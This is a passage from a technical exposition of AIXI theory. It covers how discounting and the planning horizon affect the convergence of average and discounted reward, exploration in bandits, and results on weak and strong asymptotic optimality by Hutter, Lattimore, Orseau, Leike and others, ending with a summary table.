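| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | swings between 0.47 and 0.53 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, … | 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

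In the second row, the runs eventually become much longer than a geometric agent's horizon. At the start of a long run, almost all the rewards within that horizon are the same, either 1s or 0s. A quadratic agent's horizon grows faster than the runs, so it covers more and more of them and V_k settles at 1/2. In the third row, each run is about as long as all the earlier ones together, so only a horizon that grows faster than the agent's age can cover many runs.

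The proof of the first implication rewrites the discounted value in terms of averages. Let U_j be the average of the first j rewards. Then

V_k = (1/Γ_k) · Σ_{j≥k} (γ_j - γ_{j+1}) · (j·U_j - (k-1)·U_{k-1})

Suppose all averages from some cycle onwards are within a small distance δ of a number α. Hutter shows that V_k is then within (1 + 2kγ_k/Γ_k)·δ of α. For quadratic weights, kγ_k/Γ_k equals k/(k+1), so the error is at most 3δ. For geometric weights it equals (1-γ)·k, which grows with the agent's age until the bound is useless. Hutter also proves that his conditions cannot be weakened. For every discount with non-increasing weights that violates one of them, he constructs rewards for which the corresponding implication fails.

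The proof needs weights that never rise, because otherwise some of the differences γ_j - γ_{j+1} are negative. In Hutter's simplest counterexample, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every odd cycle and 0 in every even one, but the odd cycles have weight 0. The average reward is 1/2, while the discounted value is always 0. The universal discount rises at every number that is simpler than the one before, so the theorem doesn't cover this discount.

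The two criteria can recommend different actions even when their limits are equal. In the growing-bonus example, both limits are 0 whether the agent claims the bonus in cycle 2, in cycle 1,000 or never. The theorem describes only the long run, where a single bonus has no effect.

The theorem is more informative in the work-and-holiday example. Whatever its history, an agent with quadratic weights in cycle k could work for about √k cycles, rest for k, and keep repeating this. The first stretch of work would take up at most about 1/√k of the remaining weight, and all later stretches together would take up no more than that. The best plan is at least as good, so its value is at least about 0.98 in cycle 10,000 and tends to 1 as k grows. By Hutter's second implication, the agent's average reward also tends to 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 keeps working 11 cycles in every 132, and its average stays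 at 0.92 however long it lives.

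## Matching the horizon to what the agent can learn

An agent with quadratic weights plans about as far ahead as it has already lived. AIμ can do this safely because it knows its environment. AIXI plans with ξ, which it can correct only as percepts arrive, so a longer horizon makes it rely more on untested predictions. But a short horizon can stop an agent from learning, because if it looks only a few cycles ahead, it gains little from finding out what an untried action does.

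### Predicting further ahead than the agent has lived

Hutter raised the problem of unchecked predictions in his first paper, from 2000. He had proved that ξ's predictions of the next percept approach those of μ. If the shortest program for μ has K bits, the squared differences between these predictions add up to at most about 0.35·K on average, apart from a constant, however long the agent lives. For K = 100 the total is about 35, so the agent's predictions are off by 0.1 or more in at most about 3,500 cycles on average.

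A plan over h cycles uses h such predictions in a row, and their errors can add up. If each is off by 0.001, a prediction about the next 10 cycles can be off by 0.01, and one about the next 1,000 can be off by 1, which makes it worthless. Hutter therefore objected that ξ had been proven to approximate μ only when the agent's age k is much greater than its horizon h_k. He wrote that a fixed lifetime or an infinite horizon never meets this condition, but an agent with a fixed lifetime of m = 1,000 does meet it near the end. In cycle 991 its horizon is only 10, though by then it has made almost all of its decisions. Hutter supposed that errors about distant rewards would act like random noise with little influence on the next action, but he didn't prove it.

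Hutter later softened the objection. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he noted that ξ converges to μ even for an unbounded horizon, which he called somewhat surprising, but that the convergence can be slow. He expected it to be reasonably fast if the horizon grows slowly, and listed the proof as an open problem. *A Model-Free Universal AI* uses a general theorem of this kind, which Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962. If a mixture gives the true process a positive weight, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event, however distant, tends to zero.

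A small example shows how the speed depends on the horizon. Suppose an agent gives the true environment a weight of 1/2 and splits the other half among rival environments. Each rival matches the true environment until it departs at some cycle n, and the rival that departs at cycle n has weight 1/(2n(n+1)). The table shows the probability the agent assigns to a departure after k cycles without one.

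| Age k | In the next cycle | Within 10 cycles | Within k cycles | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.1 |
| 98 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 998 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

All of these errors tend to zero. When the agent's age grows tenfold, its error about the next cycle shrinks a hundredfold, but its error about the whole future shrinks only tenfold. In the long run, its error over a horizon equal to its age also shrinks tenfold.

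AIXI's mixture converges much more slowly than this. Programs that depart from μ in cycle n have a relative weight of about 2^(-K(n)), as do programs that stop in that cycle. The probability of a departure after cycle k therefore shrinks no faster than 1/log k, like the probability of survival under the universal prior over lifetimes. This lower bound only halves between cycle 1,000 and cycle 1,000,000. A discounted agent can ignore most of the distant future. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, it needs good predictions for only 459 cycles.

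These results all concern the actions the agent takes. To choose well, it also has to predict what its other actions would do, and its percepts may contain no evidence about that. Hutter also noted this difficulty in 2000. He claimed that the share of wrong decisions made by AIXI with a bounded horizon would approach zero if its prediction errors for untaken actions were at most a constant multiple of its errors for the actions it takes. He added that some relevant environments don't satisfy this condition.

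### Giving up on the better arm

The simplest environments of this kind are bandits. In each cycle the agent chooses one of several arms, as on a row of slot machines, and each arm gives a reward with a fixed probability that the agent may not know.

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and with probability 0.2 if it is bad, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. Each success on B multiplies the odds that B is good by 4, and each failure divides them by 4, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of successes and failures. When there have been two more failures than successes, the odds are 1 to 16.

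An agent that discounts geometrically and plans perfectly keeps playing B as long as the odds stay above a threshold that depends on γ. Once they fall below it, the agent switches to A. The agent learns nothing about B by playing A, so neither the odds nor the horizon changes, and it never switches back.

| γ | Plays B while the odds exceed | Gives up when failures lead by | Chance of giving up a good B |
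|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 0.99 | 0.022 | 3 | 1/64 |
| 0.999 | 0.0022 | 5 | 1/1,024 |

If B is good, the chance that failures will ever lead by d is (0.2/0.8)^d, which gives the last column. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of settling permanently on an arm that gives a reward of 0.5 when it could have averaged 0.8. For any γ below 1, the threshold is above zero, so a long enough run of bad luck has the same result. A higher γ only makes this less likely.

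The agent is still maximising its expected discounted reward. At odds of 1 to 16 and γ = 0.9, trying B again would lower that expectation, and this remains true a million cycles later.

### Why a growing horizon helps

An agent with quadratic weights gives up on B only temporarily. Suppose it has left B at odds of 1 to 16 and considers trying it again in cycle k, until failures gain one more on successes. If B is bad, this takes 5/3 cycles on average, and each of them costs 0.3. No cycle carries more than 1/(k+1) of the remaining weight, so the expected loss is at most 0.5/(k+1). If B is good, there is a 3/4 chance that failures never gain that one, and the agent then averages 0.3 more per cycle for the rest of its life. The expected gain is therefore at least 0.225. Trying B is worthwhile when

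(1/16) · 0.225 > 0.5/(k+1)

which holds from cycle 35 on. If the trial goes badly and the odds fall to 1 to 64, the agent returns by cycle 142 at the latest, and at odds of 1 to 256 by cycle 568. If B is good, each return has at least a 3/4 chance of being the last one needed, so the agent eventually settles on B. If B is bad, the agent waits about four times as long before each new trial, so the trials take up a vanishing share of its life.

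In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter showed that the same reasoning works for a much larger class, the ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, under at least one policy, the agent visits every state infinitely often, so no mistake is permanent. He proved that an agent planning with a mixture of these processes eventually gets as much discounted value as an agent that knows the true one, provided that γ_{k+1}/γ_k tends to 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit.

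Hutter's proof first describes a simple policy that learns. Starting in some cycle k, it acts at random for Δ cycles, estimates the process from what it has seen, and then follows the best plan for that estimate. The random phase has to be long enough for a good estimate but take up only a small share of the remaining weight. With quadratic weights, 100 random cycles starting in cycle 10,000 take up 1% of it, and the share keeps falling as the agent ages. With geometric weights and γ = 0.99, they take up 63% at every age. Hutter notes that geometric weights fail his condition, and the bandit example shows that this can matter.

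The rest of the proof extends the simple policy's success to the agent that plans with the mixture. This agent maximizes the weighted average of expected value over all the processes in the mixture. If some other policy falls short of the optimum by at most 0.01 in every process, the weighted average of the agent's shortfalls can't exceed 0.01. In a process with weight 1/8, its shortfall is then at most 0.08. Hutter also shows that the weight of the true process almost surely doesn't approach zero as the agent learns, so if the other policy's shortfall approaches zero, the agent's does too.

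For a fixed lifetime of m cycles, he obtains a loss of order m^(-1/3). Acting at random for m^(2/3) cycles uses a share m^(-1/3) of the agent's life and leaves an estimation error of about the same size. With m = 1,000,000, the random phase lasts 10,000 cycles, or 1% of the agent's life, and the later plan also loses about 1%, up to a constant that depends on the process. The agent that plans with the mixture may need far longer, because its bound is this loss divided by the weight of the true process. If that weight is 2^(-20) and the constants are 1, the bound drops below 0.1 only for lifetimes of more than about 10^21 cycles, though the agent may do much better than the bound.

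These guarantees depend on the class of environments. In Heaven and Hell, where the first action determines all later rewards, no policy, including one planned with a mixture of the two versions of the environment, can get the best average reward in both.

### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including traps and environments that change late in the agent's life. To ask what an agent can still learn there, Lattimore and Hutter define two standards in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let the gap in cycle k be the difference between the value of the best policy and that of the agent's own policy, both measured from the history the agent has actually reached. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

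gap_k → 0 as k → ∞

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average gap has to vanish:

(gap_1 + gap_2 + … + gap_n)/n → 0 as n → ∞

An agent whose gap is 1 in cycles 1, 10, 100 and so on, and 0 in all others, meets the weak standard but not the strong one. After a million cycles it has made seven bad decisions. The weak standard therefore lets an agent explore forever, as long as it explores less and less often.

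Disasters count for little under both standards, because an agent that enters a trap no policy can escape has a gap of 0 from then on. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable for any learner in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

They prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, for any discount that a program can compute. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can go up for a reward of 0.5 or down for nothing. Whenever it starts a run of 29 downs, its value is at least 0.12 below the optimum. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs after some cycle T. A second environment is identical, except that after cycle T the 29th down in a row earns 1, and so does every further down. The agent never discovers this, because it never goes down 29 times in a row after T. Its value is at most 0.5, while going down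 forever is worth 0.99^28 ≈ 0.75.

The length of the run depends on the discount, but the argument works for both short and long horizons. The agent has to stop exploring to meet the strong standard, and the environment can change after it stops.

Lattimore and Hutter first show that no computable policy meets the weak standard. Given any computable policy, one can write an environment that calculates the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different one. The agent then earns 0 at every step when it could have earned 1. This result doesn't depend on the horizon either. It matters to anyone who approximates AIXI, because no deterministic program can have the guarantee for the whole class of environments. But Lattimore and Hutter point out that the hostile environment has to be about as complex as the policy, so the result may matter little where nothing is working against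 the agent.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. As Lattimore and Hutter report, he proved that no Bayesian agent with fixed starting weights is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and his key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. His *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) concerns agents whose horizon a program can calculate. This covers all the usual choices, but not the universal discount 2^(-K(k)).

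The up-and-down example shows why a Bayesian agent can stop exploring. Let p be the probability its mixture assigns to 29 downs unlocking the reward of 1. By trying, the agent gains about 0.25 if they do unlock it and loses about 0.13 if they don't, so it tries only if p is above about 1/3. The agent learns nothing about the hidden reward by going up, just as AIXI learns nothing about the deadly cliff by staying away from it, so if p starts below that, the agent never tries.

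A growing horizon solved the same problem in the bandit because a trial of B took only a few cycles at any age. In the class of all computable environments, the trial needed can lengthen as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent with quadratic weights earns 0.5 for going up and 0.25 for going down, but may earn 1 for each further down once it has gone down from some cycle t through cycle 2t. That trial takes up half of its remaining weight. The agent gains about 1/8 if the higher reward exists and loses about 1/8 if it doesn't, so in cycle 100 and cycle 1,000,000 alike, it tries only if the probability p it assigns to that reward is above about 1/2.

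### Which discounts leave room for enough exploration

A non-Bayesian agent could explore even when doing so lowers its expected reward. Lattimore and Hutter show that whether such an agent can meet the weak standard depends on its discount.

With quadratic weights, no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal in every environment. In the example where going up earns 0.5 and going down 0.25, a run of downs from cycle t to cycle 2t pulls the average value over the first 2t cycles at least 1/64 below the optimum. If the agent keeps making such runs, its average gap can't tend to zero, so a weakly optimal agent must eventually stop. After that, it can't discover a hidden reward that requires one more such run. If the reward exists, going down forever has a value of 5/8, while the agent gets at most 1/2.

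With geometric weights, a weakly optimal policy does exist. Lattimore and Hutter list all deterministic computable environments, and their agent follows the best plan for the first one that fits its history. In each cycle k, the agent also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log k cycles. Over the first million cycles, these bursts take up only about a hundred cycles.

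The agent changes its model only when experience refutes it, and the search never goes past the true environment on the list, so the agent eventually settles on one model for good. Suppose the best plan for that model still fell clearly short on average. Then infinitely many bursts would start at moments when following the best plan for the true environment would produce observations that contradict the model within some number h of cycles. With two actions, a random burst follows that plan for long enough with probability 2^(-h-1). Under geometric weights h doesn't depend on the agent's age, so one of the bursts eventually refutes the model, which contradicts the agent having settled on it.

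This guarantee may take effect very late. For γ = 0.99 and an average gap of 0.1, the proof uses h = 368, and bursts become that long only after about 10^160 cycles. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle, but it is not a reason to expect good behaviour from a geometric agent within any realistic lifetime.

Lattimore and Hutter expected their positive result to extend to effective horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of the agent's age, and their negative result to extend to horizons that repeatedly exceed some fixed fraction of that age. They left the cases in between open. They also considered environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which need no discount. All the negative results still hold in these environments, but the positive one does not.

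In 2009, Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of its parameters, including the horizon m, and he ranked the question last among his open problems by importance or interest. The results of 2011 make that ranking hard to defend, because they show that the discount can determine whether any deterministic agent meets the weak standard. They don't show that AIXI's own actions vary much with m.

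### Agents that explore at random

The proof against strong optimality relies on a cycle T after which the agent never makes a long enough run of downs. An agent that acts at random can avoid having such a cycle. Suppose that in each cycle k it goes down with probability k^(-1/29), independently of its other choices. This probability tends to zero, so the gap does too if there is no hidden reward. But the chance of 29 downs in a row shrinks only about as fast as 1/k. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, such runs never stop occurring, and the agent is certain to discover the hidden reward if there is one.

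This scheme is far too slow for practical use, since the agent still has a 62% probability of going down in cycle 1,000,000. It also depends on the bounded horizon, because no fixed exponent would be small enough if the necessary run grew with the agent's age.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that meets the strong standard in all computable probabilistic environments if its horizon is bounded. Nobody previously knew whether this was possible. The result doesn't contradict the 2011 theorem, which covers only deterministic policies.

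The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* also has a bounded horizon, but it doesn't model its environment. For each available action, it predicts the discounted reward it will receive over the next H cycles, based on what followed its earlier actions. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random instead. For any tolerance ε, one can choose these settings so that the agent's gap eventually stays at or below ε.

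The settings depend strongly on the horizon. For a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows at most one random decision in 10,000 cycles and requires predictions over 917 cycles. For γ = 0.999, it allows at most one in 100,000 and requires predictions over 11,508 cycles. The agent also has to wait those 917 or 11,508 cycles to see whether a prediction was right.

The agent's predictor must also satisfy the grain of truth condition, meaning that the possibilities it considers must include the true distribution of the agent's future rewards, which depends on how the agent behaves. As with the 2011 policy, the proof gives little indication of how long learning takes. For γ = 0.99 and two actions, it requires the agent's prediction error to fall below about 10^(-1,680).

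The guarantee extends to discounts that fall faster than some geometric sequence, because a single H then covers nearly all of the remaining weight at every age. Under quadratic weights, the H needed grows without limit as the agent ages, so no fixed H is enough and the proof doesn't apply.

Because this agent learns from the rewards that have followed its actions so far, it can undervalue long tasks that it has only seen done badly. Suppose an episode of ten cycles gives a reward of 1 if every action is "work" and nothing if the agent starts to work and then stops. Any other first action gives 0.2 at the end. If the agent learns from a predecessor that finished only one in ten of the tasks it started, it values starting to work at 0.1 and prefers the 0.2. AIXI would calculate that it can work for all ten cycles itself. For classes in which some policy can learn from any history, Hutter's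 2002 theorem guarantees that an agent planning with a mixture can do so too, but the model-free agent has no such guarantee.

Leike's 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, covers growing horizons and includes an agent called BayesExp, which explores for a whole effective horizon whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount. It chooses exploratory actions for the information they bring, so it doesn't depend on a lucky burst of random actions. BayesExp meets the weak standard if its effective horizon grows sufficiently more slowly than its age.

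The thesis also shows that if the expected gap tends to zero and the agent can recover from its mistakes, the total reward it misses grows more slowly than its age. This requires positive weights that never rise and an effective horizon that becomes negligible compared with the agent's age. Geometric weights and the weights e^(-√k)/√k, whose horizon grows with √k, satisfy these conditions, but quadratic weights don't.

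An agent with quadratic weights can still have an expected gap that tends to zero. The thesis proves this for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best plan for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. A simpler agent shows why this does not contradict the negative result for quadratic weights. At cycle 2^j, it decides with probability 1/j to go down until cycle 2^(j+1). Around cycle 1,000,000 this probability is 1/20, and it keeps falling, so the expected gap tends to zero. But the agent is also certain to make such runs infinitely often, and each one pulls its average value at least 1/64 below the optimum, so its average gap over a single life never settles at zero.

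### Results by type of horizon

In the table, "all environments" means all deterministic computable ones unless it says otherwise, and "weak" and "strong" refer to asymptotic optimality.

| Horizon | Proved | Refuted | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | In ergodic processes, an agent planning with a mixture approaches the best average reward as m grows | The same for every class of environments (Heaven and Hell) | How large m has to be for AIXI in practice |
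| Receding horizon h | ξ's predictions over the next h cycles converge for the actions taken | That the agent tries every action that would pay off in the long run | Whether the optimality theorems carry over, since they assume fixed weights |
| Geometric weights | A weak policy exists; a randomised agent is strong in all computable probabilistic environments; a model-free agent comes within any chosen ε, given a grain of truth | That a Bayesian agent always finds the better arm; that AIXI is weak; that a deterministic policy can be strong | Whether AIXI becomes weak if it also explores in bursts, which Lattimore and Hutter expected |
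| Weights with a horizon that grows more slowly than age, such as e^(-√k)/√k | In ergodic processes, an agent planning with a mixture learns to act optimally; BayesExp is weak if the growth is slow enough | That AIXI is weak; that a deterministic policy can be strong | How fast ξ's predictions converge over such a horizon |
| Quadratic weights, with a horizon equal to age | The same result for ergodic processes; the expected gap of Thompson sampling tends to zero | That any deterministic policy is weak | Whether this extends to every horizon proportional to age, which Lattimore and Hutter expected |
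| No discount, total reward at most 1 | No positive result for all environments | That a deterministic policy can be strong, or a computable one weak | Which smaller classes of environments allow learning |
| No last cycle and no weights | ξ's predictions converge for the actions taken, perhaps very slowly | That even AIμ behaves well in every environment (work-and-holiday) | Whether AIXI behaves correctly in the "weakly separable" environments of Hutter's conjecture |
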